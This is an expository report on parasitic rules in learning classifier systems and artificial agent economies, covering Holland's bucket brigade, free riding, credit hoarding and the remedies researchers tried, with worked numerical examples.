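# Parasitic rules in learning classifier systems and artificial economies of agents

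## Learning systems built from rules that compete for credit

A learning classifier system is a computer program that learns by trial and error and stores what it learns as a population of small if-then rules. John Holland, the American computer scientist best known for the genetic algorithm, introduced the design in the 1970s. Each rule has a number, its credit, which goes up when the rule seems to have helped and down when it seems not to have. Rules with more credit act more often, and in many versions the system also copies them more often. An artificial economy of agents works similarly, but its parts may be whole small programs, and credit is explicitly treated as money. Agents bid for the right to act, pay one another and can go bankrupt. An agent here is one part of a learning system, with a condition for acting, an action and a store of credit.

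Both kinds of system are prone to parasitic rules, which are parts that come to collect credit without helping the whole earn any reward. Because credit determines which parts act and multiply, parasitic rules can spread at the expense of useful ones. Much of the work on these systems since the late 1970s has gone into finding a way of distributing credit that does not sustain parasitic rules.

### Credit for a reward that comes late

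In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, whose total it tries to maximize over time. Nobody shows it the right action, and rewards are often sparse. A simulated robot in a maze may get 100 points for reaching food and nothing for any step on the way, so after a success it has learned only that the whole walk worked. It still has to work out which steps deserve the 100 points. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described this in 1961 as the credit-assignment problem.

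*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, gives the example of a walker who must turn left at the first traffic light and right at the second to reach the station. The two lights look alike, so the walker must remember which one this is. A learner told only whether it arrived has to work out, over many attempts, that this fact was worth remembering out of everything it saw. The problem is harder when the learner consists of many parts, because it must then assign credit both to earlier steps and to the right part among several that were active at the same moment.

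Credit assignment is still an open problem in current systems. Two surveys of how developers train language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), treat it as the central technical difficulty, since a model may go through many reasoning steps and tool calls and receive only one mark for success or failure at the end.

Without a market, a program can still tackle the problem by estimating how good each situation is and moving towards better ones, or by trying out whole strategies and keeping the best scorers. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argued that neither approach offered much hope on very large problems with the methods of the day. Standard ways of estimating values had to either enumerate the situations or measure progress after every action, and such a measure may be very hard to learn.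 Searching over whole strategies meant searching an enormous space in which similar strategies can score very differently. They proposed grading the pieces of a strategy separately so that evolution could improve it piece by piece, which requires someone or something to set the grades.

Prices offered a way to do this without a central judge. Suppose the robot is three moves from the food. Rule C makes the last move and collects 100, so it can afford to pay 90 for the right to act. The 90 goes to rule B, which brought the robot to the square where C could take over. B can therefore afford to pay 80 to rule A, which acted before it. None of the rules contains a map of the maze, but the price at each square becomes an estimate of the reward ahead. A rule that moves the robot into a dead end pays its bid, but no later rule pays it. Rules that must act in order before reward arrives form a chain,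 and Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, compares them to the middlemen between a producer and a shop. Holland's bucket brigade was probably the first version of this payment scheme.

In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute described how he wanted the mechanism to work. The market price would come to estimate the future reward from using a given agent, the market would pick the agent with the highest estimate, and a new agent could enter only if it had greater expected value than its direct competitors. He called the system Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that prices let people coordinate on knowledge that no central authority could gather. The mechanism depends on payments tracking what each agent contributes, and when they don't, it rewards the wrong agents just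 as efficiently.

### How credit turns into copies

The damage was greater because credit in Holland's systems decided which rules had offspring as well as which rule acted next. Offspring were produced by the genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Holland's *Genetic Algorithms* describes it as a cycle. The program starts with a population of random strings of 0s and 1s, each encoding a candidate solution (here, a rule), and gives each string a fitness score. Selection picks high-scoring strings as parents. Crossover lines up two parents, cuts both at the same random point and swaps the tails. For example, cutting 110100 and 001011 after the second digit produces 111011 and 000100. Mutation flips roughly one symbol in every 10,000. The offspring then replace low-scoring strings, keeping the population the same size, and the cycle repeats.

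In Holland's standard classifier system, as Bull describes it, each rule kept a single number, its strength, which the system used to choose both actions and parents. A rule with unearned credit therefore acts too often and also produces offspring, which replace weaker rules. Some of those weaker rules may be early links in a useful chain that payment has not reached yet.

### Parasitic rules and four faults

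A parasitic rule gains credit through activity that adds nothing to the system's reward or lowers it. A rule is parasitic if it gains more credit than it pays out and the whole system would collect at least as much reward if the rule were absent and the others could take its turns. Identical copies have to be removed together in this test. Otherwise, each of two copies of an excellent rule would look useless, because the other could stand in for it. Baum and Durdanovic describe the parasites that lower reward as agents that "earn money while harming the system".

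A rule is not parasitic merely because it is bad. Any trial-and-error learner produces many bad rules, such as one that turns the robot into walls. If that rule loses credit each time it does so, the payments are working correctly.

Unearned credit can come about in several ways, and four faults need separate names:

- Free riding: a rule takes a share of the reward by being active when the reward arrives. Example: one rule moves the robot onto the food, another posts a message that no other rule uses, and each gets 50 of the 100 points.
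- Credit hoarding: a rule uses the credit it has accumulated to keep winning or holding the right to act without earning it by results. Example: a rule that saved 1,000 points in an easy maze goes on bidding 100 to turn left in a new maze where left is a dead end, and better rules with 50 points each cannot get a turn.
- Credit created from nothing: a payment adds more to the receiver than it takes from the payer, so rules can grow rich with no reward coming in. Example: two rules trigger each other in a loop, each paying 10 while the other receives 12, and the robot stands still.
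- Overgenerality: a rule applies in too many situations, is right in some and wrong in others, and lives on the average. Example: "always turn left" earns 100 at one junction and 0 at another, so with an average of 50 it outbids a rule that would reliably earn 40 by turning right at the second junction.

These rules do not all fit the definition equally well. A free rider is a parasite by definition, and so are both rules in the money loop. A hoarder drawing on saved credit is losing credit overall, so strictly speaking it becomes parasitic only if keeping the right to act also lets it keep collecting credit. The overgeneral rule in the example helps at the first junction and does harm at the second, so whether the system would be better off without it depends on how often the robot reaches each one.

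They are worth distinguishing because a cure for one may not work on another. Conservation of credit, which requires that one side of any payment gains exactly what the other loses, stops the money loop but not the free rider, whose 50 points came out of a real reward. Kwee and colleagues criticise Holland's systems because money in them could be "generated out of nothing", and say that Baum's machines close further loopholes that let an agent profit from actions that don't benefit the whole system.

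### The free rider as a herdsman

Economists described the free-rider problem long before anyone programmed it. In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked why the cattle on common pastures were so stunted and the grass so bare. According to the economics website Econlib, he answered that a herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but shares the loss with everybody else. Hardin (1968) made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, putting the herdsman's gain from one more animal at nearly +1 and his part of the damage from overgrazing at only a fraction of −1. If the extra animal does damage L to the pasture and n herdsmen share it equally, the owner gains 1 − L/n while the group gains 1 − L. With ten herdsmen and damage of 2, the owner gains 0.8 and the group loses 1. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals.

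Baum and Durdanovic apply this to Holland's systems, where many rules are active at once, no single rule clearly owns the reward, and the active rules usually share it. If four rules split a reward of 100, each gets 25. If a fifth rule then becomes active and its message interferes with the others, cutting the reward to 80, each rule gets 16. The fifth rule gains 16 points, but the other four lose 9 each, and the system as a whole loses 20. If the fifth rule's bid costs it 2 points, joining is profitable for it as long as the total reward stays above 10.

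A well-known reply to Hardin's account of human commons is that many communities have managed shared resources without collapse. Wikipedia's article *Tragedy of the commons* makes this point and cites Elinor Ostrom, who received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing how they do it. Ostrom's communities regulated who had access, but rules in a classifier system cannot make agreements or punish cheats unless the programmer builds in the means, so Hardin's model fits them rather better than it fits herdsmen.

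Hardin proposed private property "or something formally like it" as the remedy for an overgrazed pasture, and auctioning the right to enter as one option for crowded national parks. Baum later applied similar measures inside a computer, using property rights and conservation of credit together.

Unlike the herdsman, the rule does no calculation. Selection is enough to fill a population with rules that look greedy. When an agent "bids", the program compares stored or computed numbers and lets the agent with the highest one act. When researchers say that agents learn to bid accurately, they mean that agents with badly set numbers lost their money and disappeared, or that an update formula corrected the numbers. When Kwee and colleagues write that agents in one early system could "steal", they mean that an agent's action could move credit out of another agent's account. Baum and Durdanovic justify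 the word "agent" with a textbook definition, "just something that perceives and acts", and Baum's title refers to an economy of idiots. Even in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), where the agents are language models, no agent decides what to offer, because each gets a bid when it enters the population and the bid never changes.

### Chronology

- 1976–1978: Holland proposes the classifier system and, with Judith Reitman, builds the first one, CS-1, which learns a maze with seven locations. CS-1 adjusts each rule's predicted reward after the event, and its rules make no payments to one another.
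- 1980: Holland revises the design around the bucket brigade. Rules now pay other rules, and this becomes the standard architecture for many years.
- 1983: Douglas Lenat publishes EURISKO, a program that learns new heuristics, or rules of thumb.
- 1987–1989: Jürgen Schmidhuber describes the PSALMs (Prototypical Self-referential Associating Learning Mechanisms), whose agents can modify other agents and transfer credit. Kwee and colleagues, Schmidhuber among them, call these the first systems to enforce conservation of credit. His neural bucket brigade of 1989 brings conservation to a neural network, with connection weight as the money.
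- 1994–1995: Interest in classifier systems has waned, because Holland's full design proved hard to get working. Stewart Wilson strips it down in ZCS and then, in XCS, makes a rule's breeding fitness depend on how accurately it predicts reward. The field revives.
- 1996–2000: Baum, later with Igor Durdanovic, builds the Hayek machines, which auction control of the whole world to one agent at a time.
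- 2020: *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns each agent into a reinforcement learner in its own right and sells the right to act in Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.
- 2026: Qi and colleagues run a Hayek-style economy in which each agent is a pair of prompts to one shared language model. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner, and agents whose wealth falls below zero leave the population.

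## How Holland's bucket brigade pays its rules

In the design that Holland settled on in 1980, rules read and post messages, and they pay one another for the messages they use. Holland later patented a version with Arthur Burks. In the patent, *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, granted in 1987, they call the rules classifiers and compare them to the instructions of an ordinary program. An ordinary instruction runs when its turn comes and finds its data at an address. A classifier runs whenever a message of the right form exists, without waiting for a turn or using an address, so many classifiers can run at once.

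### Messages, conditions and the cycle

A message is a string of 0s and 1s of fixed length. A rule's condition has the same length but may also contain the symbol #, which means "don't care". The condition 1#1 matches 101 and 111, while 1## matches all four messages that begin with 1. A rule may have several conditions, all of which must hold. A negative condition holds only when no message matches it. The action part uses the same three symbols, but there # means "copy this digit from the message that matched". A rule with condition 1## and action 0## turns 101 into 001.

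The system works in cycles:

1. Detectors, which are the system's senses, turn what they register into messages and put them on the message list. Every rule can read this list.
2. The program compares every condition with every message and picks out the rules whose conditions hold.
3. Each of these rules makes a bid to post its own message.
4. The list has limited room, so the program keeps the messages with the highest bids. In some versions it draws the winners by lot, with better odds for higher bids.
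5. The new messages replace the old ones. Some of them carry codes that trigger an action in the world, such as moving a wheel.
6. The winners pay their bids to the rules whose messages they used, and the next cycle begins.

Holland and Burks illustrate this with a simulated robot that looks for a certain kind of object. Its messages have 16 digits. The first shows whether the message came from a detector, the next twelve describe the object, and the last three give its position. The condition 1111000######100 means that an object of the right kind is in view, to the left, and not yet adjacent. The rule with this condition posts a 4. On the next cycle, another rule responds to the 4 by posting an 8, which turns the robot's gaze 15 degrees to the left. The two rules repeat this until the object is in the centre. A different pair then drives the robot forward, and a last pair stops it beside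 the object.

The number 4 is arbitrary, and any other number would work as long as one rule posts it and another responds to it. These internal messages let one rule create the conditions for another without acting on the world. Credit also passes back along them, from the rule that responds to the rule that posted the message.

### The bid and the update

In the simplest version a rule's bid is a fixed fraction k of its strength. A rule that wins then updates its strength as follows:

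new strength = old strength − bid + payments from the rules it enabled + any reward

The program labels each message with the rule that posted it, so the payment can reach that rule. If a winning rule needed messages from two other rules, those two split its bid equally. No rule is paid for a negative condition, since no particular rule is responsible for the absence of a message.

Most versions also scale the bid by specificity, the fraction of positions in the condition that hold a 0 or 1. The robot's condition above has 10 such positions out of 16, a specificity of 0.625. With k = 0.1 and a strength of 100, the rule bids 0.1 × 0.625 × 100 = 6.25. A rule of equal strength with five such positions bids half as much. This scaling favours rules that fit the situation closely.

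*Method of controlling a classifier system* (Holland and Burks, 1989) added support as another factor in the bid. A rule bids more when the messages it responds to came from high bidders, so those messages are more likely to have an effect.

The same patent sets out three taxes, each subtracted from a rule's strength during the update. A head tax takes a little strength from every rule, including those that never bid and would otherwise keep their strength forever. A bid tax falls on every rule that bids, and mainly hurts rules whose conditions are so broad that they bid constantly but seldom win. A producer tax falls on the winners, and weakens rules that keep posting messages without earning anything from them.

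Versions of the design differ in which rules get the reward. In the 1987 patent, every rule active when the system reaches its goal has the full payoff added to its strength, so a reward of 100 adds 400 to the total strength if four rules are active. According to Bull, Holland's 1985 paper shared the reward among all the rules that had posted a message, while his 1986 paper gave it only to the rule behind the system's last output. Sharing leaves room for free riders. So does the payment scheme that Bull describes as standard, in which all the winners of the previous cycle split a common pool of bids, whether or not any rule used their messages.

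In their 1989 patent, Holland and Burks gave the system a treasury that pays out rewards and collects taxes, keeping total strength constant. A rule that responds to a detector message pays its bid to the treasury, because no other rule supplied the message. Kwee and colleagues' complaint that Holland's systems could create money out of nothing therefore applies better to the 1987 patent than to the 1989 one.

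### A chain of three rules

Suppose three rules must act in order. Rule A responds to a detector message, B responds to A's message, and C responds to B's message and earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100, k is 0.1, and there are no taxes or specificity factors. A pays its bid to the treasury, B pays A, and C pays B.

On the first pass each rule bids 10. A pays 10 and receives 10 from B, so it still has 100. B also breaks even. C pays 10 and receives the reward, which brings it to 190. On the second pass C bids 19. B pays 10, receives 19 and rises to 109. A still gets 10 from B and stays at 100. A's strength first rises on the third pass, when B bids 10.9.

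| After pass | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 101 | 125 | 344 |
| 4 | 103 | 147 | 410 |
| 5 | 108 | 173 | 469 |
| 10 | 163 | 338 | 686 |
| 20 | 391 | 647 | 891 |
| 50 | 899 | 970 | 995 |
| 100 | 998 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The strengths of A, B and C all approach 1,000. At that strength every bid is 100, so each rule earns exactly what it pays, and the treasury gets back the 100 that it paid as reward. In the maze example at the start of the report, each rule kept a profit of 10, but such a profit doesn't last under this update. A rule that earns more than it pays grows stronger, so it bids more, until the profit is gone.

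In *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, Grefenstette (1988) proved that this holds for a chain of any length. In equilibrium, each rule's bid equals the bid it receives from the next rule, so if all the rules bid the same fraction of their strength, their strengths must be equal. His version multiplies the reward by k before paying it, so his strengths settle at 100 where Holland's settle at 1,000, but this is only a difference of units. He also warned that real systems are unlikely to reach equilibrium, because rewards vary and a rule may belong to several chains. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, Holland (2006) judged that methods built on fixed points are of limited help in understanding how systems of many adapting parts develop.

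The rules' strengths approach equilibrium slowly. C's strength gets halfway from 100 to 1,000 after 7 passes, B's after 17 and A's after 27. Each further link adds about ten passes, or 1/k, so the first rule in a chain of ten would need nearly a hundred successful passes to get halfway. A larger k speeds this up, but it also makes strengths swing more with each lucky or unlucky reward.

The genetic algorithm runs during this delay. In an example from the 1989 patent, it replaces the three weakest of eight rules at once. If the same procedure ran on the chain after ten passes, it would breed from C, which has a strength of 686, and might well delete A, which has 163, even though C can never earn its reward until A has acted. New rules receive a starting strength from the treasury, and a new rule that starts with 200 would outrank A before doing anything.

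Holland and Burks had a partial answer in the robot example. They included a ninth rule that responds to any of the numbers 4 to 7, which the robot's stage-setting rules post, and then posts a 0, which moves nothing. This rule stays active throughout the search, so it is active when the reward arrives, and its bids go to whichever stage-setting rule has just triggered it. On the next run, credit from the end of the search can reach the rules at the beginning in one step. The ninth rule differs from a free rider in where its credit goes next, but the two look the same if judged only by what they do to the robot.

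### The same arithmetic as temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a family of methods that Richard Sutton analysed in 1988. The learner keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come from each state of the world, and after every move it corrects the estimate for the state it has just left, using the estimate for the state it has reached:

V(old state) ← V(old state) + α × [reward + γ × V(new state) − V(old state)]

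Here α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner can update before the task ends because it uses the next estimate in place of the rewards still to come.

The bucket brigade does the same sum. Multiplying both sides of the strength update by k turns strengths into bids, and for a rule in a fixed chain the result is:

own bid ← own bid + k × [reward + next rule's bid − own bid]

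This is the temporal-difference formula with k as the learning rate and no discount (γ = 1). The bid serves as the value estimate, so the bids in the example settle at 100, the size of the reward, while the strengths settle at ten times that.

Without a discount, a chain of thirty rules ends up with the same strengths as a chain of three, so the payments don't favour the shorter route. Stewart Wilson encountered this problem in ANIMAT, his 1985 system for a simulated animal looking for food. According to Bull, Wilson first gave each rule an estimate of the number of steps left to the food, and the system divided the rule's strength by that estimate when choosing an action. In ZCS, nine years later, Wilson added an explicit discount to the bucket brigade.

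Taxes have a similar effect. If each acting rule in the example also lost 1 per cent of its strength to a tax, C would settle at 909, B at 826 and A at 751. Each rule would have about 91 per cent of its successor's strength, as if γ were 0.91. A tax meant to remove idle rules would therefore also leave the early rules in a chain weaker than the later ones, and the effect would be greatest in long chains.

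The methods Sutton analysed attach their estimates to states, while the bucket brigade attaches them to rules. Grefenstette saw an advantage in this, since a large problem has far too many states to keep a number for each. But a rule can act in several states, and it has only one strength for all of them. He built a small example, which he likened to the end of a game of Othello, in which one rule led to a reward of 1,000 from one state and to nothing from another. An earlier rule that led only to the worthless state still became strong, because its successor had gained strength from rewards in the other state. After 1,000 games that earlier rule had a strength of 644, while the alternative move, which reliably led to a reward of 300, had a strength of 300. The system therefore kept choosing the losing move. It averaged 526 points out of a possible 650, against 628 for an older scheme that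 rewards every rule that took part at the end of each game.

Grefenstette concluded that a rule's strength under the bucket brigade predicts the payment it will receive from the next rule, which may differ from the reward the environment will give. In his example, only one rule acted at a time and there was no breeding, so neither free riders nor bad offspring can explain the result.

Competition and reproduction make the two methods differ further. A temporal-difference learner can give a state a poor estimate and correct it later, because the state remains in its table. A classifier with low strength acts less often, so its strength has fewer chances to be corrected, and the genetic algorithm may delete it first. The set of rules changes while the system is still evaluating them.

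Grefenstette tested the complete system, in which the strengths of rules decided both which ones acted and which ones reproduced, on a grid of 288 states. Each run through the grid took eight moves, and the best possible reward was 1,000. Moving at random earned 250 on average. The final rules of the bucket-brigade system earned 468, and those of the end-of-run scheme earned 632. The bucket brigade did worse even though eight moves is a short chain for a method meant to carry credit over long ones. Grefenstette didn't regard the comparison as conclusive, because the systems had many settings and there was little experience in tuning them.

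The equal strengths within a chain were more useful for identifying which rules belonged together than for judging which rules were good. Grefenstette's system, RUDI, evolved whole lists of rules and chose actions by the end-of-run scores. It used bucket-brigade strengths only to sort each list, so that rules of similar strength, which had probably worked in the same chain, were next to each other and passed to the offspring together. RUDI earned 943, compared with 791 for a version without the sorting.

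### Chains and exceptions without a supervisor

Holland wanted these payments to produce good individual rules, and he also expected the rules to organise themselves, because a rule that fits in with strong rules gets paid for it.

Chains of rules were meant to grow through tags, short patterns of digits in a message that only certain rules respond to. If a mutation gives a rule's message a tag that a strong rule responds to, the strong rule pays the mutant. The mutant's strength rises, and the genetic algorithm copies it along with its tag. Holland and Burks expected clusters of related rules to gather around successful tags in this way. Another rule could then call a whole cluster by posting the cluster's tag, much as a programmer calls a subroutine.

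Rules were meant to specialise by forming a default hierarchy, in which a broad rule covers the usual case and narrower rules cover the exceptions. A robot might have the default "approach any object" and the exception "back away from a hot object". This takes far fewer rules than having a separate one for every kind of object, and it lets the system start with a crude rule and refine it later. The exception should outbid the default when both apply because its condition is more specific, so the default's condition doesn't have to list the exceptions.

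The bidding formula supports this only at first. Suppose that one object in ten is hot, that the right action earns 100 and the wrong one nothing, and that the specificities are 0.25 for the default and 0.5 for the exception. With strengths of 100, the default bids 2.5 and the exception 5. If the program draws winners in proportion to their bids, the exception wins two draws in three over hot objects. But each rule's bid then moves towards what the rule earns per turn, whatever its specificity. The exception's bid settles at 100 and the default's at about 95, so the default wins nearly half of the draws over hot objects and burns the robot. Because the default bids a smaller fraction of its strength, its strength is also higher, at almost 3,800 against 2,000, and the genetic algorithm will therefore select it more often as a parent. If the highest bidder always wins, the exception does better,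 but its lead still shrinks towards zero, because the default's bid also climbs towards 100 when it acts only where it is right.

Holland and Burks soon added a supervisor to the system. Their 1989 patent describes a "monitor-accountant", a central program that watches the whole system. Local payments still grade the rules, but this program intervenes when the payments fall short. It adjusts the rates of mutation and crossover, creates new rules when too few messages appear, and weakens the rules that are active when an attempt runs out of time. It can also detect rules that work in sequence and add others to carry payments back to the early ones faster.

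## Free riders and broken chains in Holland's classifier systems

The monitor-accountant that Holland and Burks added could weaken every rule that was active when an attempt failed, but it could not identify a useless rule that was active when one succeeded. Such a rule takes a share of the reward, so the useful rules earn less and bid less. The system may then choose a worse course of action, which often does more damage than the lost share itself.

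### A useless rule that changes the route

Suppose a robot stands at a junction where two rules compete to move it. B1 takes it to a room where rule C earns a reward of 100, and B2 takes it to one where rule D earns 60. C pays its bid to B1, and D pays its bid to B2. As before, each bid is a tenth of the rule's strength (k = 0.1), and the program tries both routes often enough for all the strengths to settle.

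With only these four rules, each rule's bid settles at the amount it earns. B1 ends up bidding 100 and B2 60, so B1 wins at the junction.

Suppose a new rule P responds to a detector message in C's room and posts a message that no other rule uses. The active rules split the reward equally, so C and P get 50 each. P pays B1 nothing, because the message it responds to came from a detector. The bids of C and B1 now settle at 50, while B2 still bids 60.

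| | C's bid | B1's bid | B2's bid | Room chosen | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without P | 100 | 100 | 60 | C's | 100 |
| With P | 50 | 50 | 60 | D's | 60 |

The first room is still worth 100 points, but the system takes 60 instead because B1's income no longer reflects the room's value. P's strength settles at 500, the same as C's and B1's, so the genetic algorithm is as likely to breed from P as from either of them. More copies of P reduce what C keeps, to 33 points with two copies and 25 with three.

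The mistake also tends to last. Once B2 wins every time, C and B1 no longer act, so their strengths don't change. Even if the program deleted P, B1 would keep bidding 50 until something let it act again. Choosing the winner at random, with odds proportional to the bids, keeps both routes in use, so the system can recover. While P is there, though, the system averages 78 points a run, compared with 85 without it.

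Lane (1992), in *Artificial Worlds and Economics*, a survey written for economists, accepts that a rule gets its share whether or not it contributed to the reward. He expects the system to separate the helpful rules from the others statistically, through experience. This is reasonable for a rule that acts at random, since it will pay its bid on many runs that earn nothing. It doesn't work for P, which is active exactly when C is and has the same record. Distinguishing the two would require comparing runs with P to runs without it. Lane counts it as an advantage that the system saves memory by not recording which rules acted together.

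Paying every active rule in full, as the 1987 patent did, protects C's income but produces the opposite error, making a poor room look good. If a useless rule Q in D's room also responds to B2's message, D and Q get 60 each, both end up bidding 60, and both pay B2. B2 therefore bids 120 for a room worth 60 and beats B1's 100.

### Free riders that make the winning move

Lane calls the fault "free-riding" and applies the term to a less obvious case, in which the free rider makes the right move.

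Suppose either of two versions of C can make the last move and earn 100. The linked version responds to a message from B, the rule before it, and pays B for it. The unlinked version responds only to the detectors and pays B nothing. If the two versions take equal turns, B acts every time but gets paid only every other time, so its bid settles at 50 instead of 100. With four unlinked copies and one linked rule, also taking equal turns, B's bid settles at 20. If B becomes so weak that the genetic algorithm deletes it, neither version of C can earn anything, because B no longer brings the robot to the right place.

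The unlinked version has two advantages. It can act whenever the linked version can, and sometimes when the linked version can't. It also appears earlier, because the system has to discover that C's move earns a reward before it can usefully link C to anything. By the time a linked version appears, the unlinked one is already strong.

Whether the unlinked version is a parasite therefore changes over time. At first it is the best rule the system has, and the linked version is a modified copy of it. Once the linked version can act in its place every time, the system would do better without the original.

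### Old credit spent in a new place

Hoarding, by contrast, arises because a rule's strength serves as both a record of its past success and its budget for bidding. That strength stays the same when the robot moves to another room, so the rule can't adjust its bid to how well it works there.

Suppose rule R can act in both the kitchen and the hall. It has been earning 100 a turn in the kitchen, so its strength is 1,000 and it bids 100. Then the kitchen closes and the robot works only in the hall, where R earns nothing. Rule S would earn 20 there every turn, and it bids 20. R loses a tenth of its strength each turn, so it wins sixteen turns before its bid drops below 20. Over those turns, the system earns 320 points less than it would have if S had acted.

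R's payments also inflate the strength of other rules, since its bids go to whichever rule brought the robot into the hall. If that rule started with a strength of 100, it has 348 after the sixteen turns and bids 35 to reach a place worth 20, even though the hall has not yet produced any reward. This is a temporary form of the error that Grefenstette built into his Othello-like example, where a rule grew strong on payments from a successor that had earned its own strength elsewhere.

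One merit of tying bids to strength is that a hoarder has to spend its hoard. R pays a tenth of what it has for each turn, so it can't keep winning the hall forever on savings alone. It can if it keeps getting new income from the kitchen, but then R is an overgeneral rule, which needs a different cure. Baum later separated the two roles of strength by giving each agent both a store of money and a bid.

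### Why long chains break

Even a chain with no free riders may not last long enough to become strong. Each additional link delays credit to the first rule by about ten passes, and the genetic algorithm keeps deleting rules in the meantime.

The longer a chain of rules is, the less likely it is to survive while its first rule gains strength. Suppose each rule has a one in 1,000 chance of being deleted on each pass, and the chain has to stay whole until its first rule is halfway to its final strength. A chain of three rules takes 27 passes to get there and survives 92 per cent of the time. A chain of ten takes about 100 passes and survives 37 per cent of the time. A chain of thirty takes about 300 passes, and its chance of surviving is roughly one in 8,000. A longer chain has more rules that could be deleted, and each must survive for more passes. The real odds are probably worse, since classifier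 systems delete weak rules first and the early rules in a chain are the weak ones.

New rules can also break a chain even when no rule is deleted. A new rule's starting strength depends on the strength of its parents, so a faulty copy of a strong rule starts out strong. In the three-rule chain of the previous section, C had a strength of 686 after ten passes and B had 338. Suppose C has an offspring that starts with C's strength but, because of a bad mutation, responds to A's message and makes a useless move. The offspring outbids B for the next seven passes, so C cannot earn the reward on any of them.

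Chains are also hard to form in the first place. Holland had hoped that mutation and crossover would produce the matching tags that link rules. In 1988, George Robertson and Rick Riolo tested classifier systems on predicting the next letter in a sequence. Some sequences require a chain. If the letters a, b, a, c repeat, the letter after "a" depends on the letter before it, so one rule has to leave a message for the next. Lane cites Robertson and Riolo's work as evidence that useful links are unlikely to arise by chance, at least quickly enough to help.

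The remedy was the triggered chaining operator, a procedure designed to link rules. It picks a rule that has just gained strength and another that was active one step earlier, then copies both. It adds a tag to the message of the earlier rule's copy and requires that tag in the condition of the later rule's copy. The program has no evidence that the earlier rule helped, but if it didn't, the new pair should gain too little strength to survive.

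Riolo tested this in 1989 on a network of 16 states arranged in four levels, and Lane reports the scores. The system starts at the first level and makes three moves to reach the fourth, where only one of the four states gives a reward. The highest possible score is 1,000.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 150 |
| With the chaining operator | about 400 after 3,000 trials, with little improvement later |
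| With the operator and two measures against free riders | over 600 after 3,000 trials, nearly 800 after 12,000 |
| With a further measure for rarely visited paths | over 900 after 12,000 trials |

Without the operator, the system learned the last move and almost nothing before it.

One of the two measures against free riders added support to the bid, so that a rule bid more when more of the current messages matched its condition. This favours the linked version of C, which has B's message behind it, over the unlinked version. The other measure allowed only rules that had bid in the current period to be deleted. When the system bred new rules in C's situation, it therefore deleted other rules that bid there, including the surplus unlinked copies of C. The early links were safe because they bid at other times.

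The most informative of these results is from the system with only the chaining operator, which stayed at about 400 even with more training. More training should have helped if slow credit had been its only problem. The score doubled when Riolo made the two changes against free riders. He made them together, so the scores don't show which mattered more, and the second change also protects early links from deletion. Even for a very short chain of three moves, it took a special operator and three further measures to score above 900.

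Riolo had studied longer sequences two years earlier, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd International Conference on Genetic Algorithms* (1987). He found that strength passed back along a chain as Holland intended, but that the system needed many trials to move strength from one chain to another when the rewards changed. Bridging rules, like the ninth rule in Holland and Burks's robot example, greatly reduced the number of repetitions needed.

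Bridging rules have a drawback that Riolo's result doesn't remove. Where active rules share the reward, a bridging rule takes a share just as P does, which leaves less for the rule that made the last move. It then passes its credit to whichever early rules trigger it, including any that were active but did nothing useful. So a bridging rule helps only if those early rules helped earn the reward.

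### Parasites that borrow a message

In *Memory Exploitation in Learning Classifier Systems* (1994), Robert Smith gave a classifier system a task that tested only its use of memory. The system had to invent its own internal messages to keep track of what it had seen. The genetic algorithm found a fairly effective set of messages, but rules that Smith called "parasites" limited their effectiveness. He concluded that such rules might be inevitable in any system that has to evolve its own internal symbols.

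A rule can get paid for posting the same message as another rule, even when the message leads to a mistake. Suppose a robot sees a light that is red half the time and green half the time. One step later the light is gone, and the robot earns 100 for turning left if it was red or right if it was green. Rule H posts a 4 when the light is red, and rule C responds to a 4 by turning left, which earns 100 on every red light. Then a mutation produces rule Q, which posts a 4 when the light is green. C wrongly turns left and pays Q just as it pays H.

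C's income falls to an average of 50, so its bid settles at about 50. H and Q both receive that bid, and their strengths both settle at about 500. The payments give the system no reason to prefer H to Q, even though H is always right and Q is always wrong.

Q also hinders a better rule. To handle green lights properly, the system needs one rule to post something else, such as a 5, and another to respond to the 5 by turning right. Neither rule earns anything until both exist, while Q gets a payment of 50 for posting a 4 in the same situation.

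The bucket brigade worked as designed here. It pays a rule for supplying a message that another rule uses, and C did use Q's message. Taxing idle rules or tracking the money more strictly would not single out Q, because Q is active, C pays it, and the money came from a genuine reward.

### Taxes, smaller message lists and corporations

Taxes were the easiest remedy to add, and they work well against rules that do nothing. Wilson's 1987 BOOLE system, which learned tasks with an immediate reward, taxed rules that matched the situation but recommended an action other than the one chosen. Bull notes that in ZCS, which has the same tax, a rule can survive only if it regularly receives a high reward.

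P regularly receives a high reward, so taxes don't remove it. If every acting rule loses a further 1 per cent of its strength, P and C both settle at 455 instead of 500. B1's bid falls from 50 to 41 and B2's falls from 60 to 50, and the robot still goes to the wrong room.

BOOLE also made parents give up part of their own strength to their offspring, and in ZCS they gave up half. This limits the damage from a faulty new rule. In the chain described above, C's bad offspring would start with a strength of 343 instead of 686, and it would outbid B for one pass instead of seven. But C's own strength would also drop to 343, so a successful rule loses strength each time the system copies it.

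Limiting the size of the message list counters free riders more directly. If the list had room for only one new message, P could be active only by winning the place from C, and then no reward would arrive and P would lose its bid. But a bridging rule could not be active alongside the chain either, and no rule could combine messages from two others.

Wilson went further in ANIMAT and removed the message list. Every rule proposes a move, so no rule can collect credit by posting messages that no other rule uses, and Smith's parasites have no messages to borrow. The simulated animal also has no memory. It could not solve the problem of the walker at the two identical traffic lights, because it cannot record which light it has already passed.

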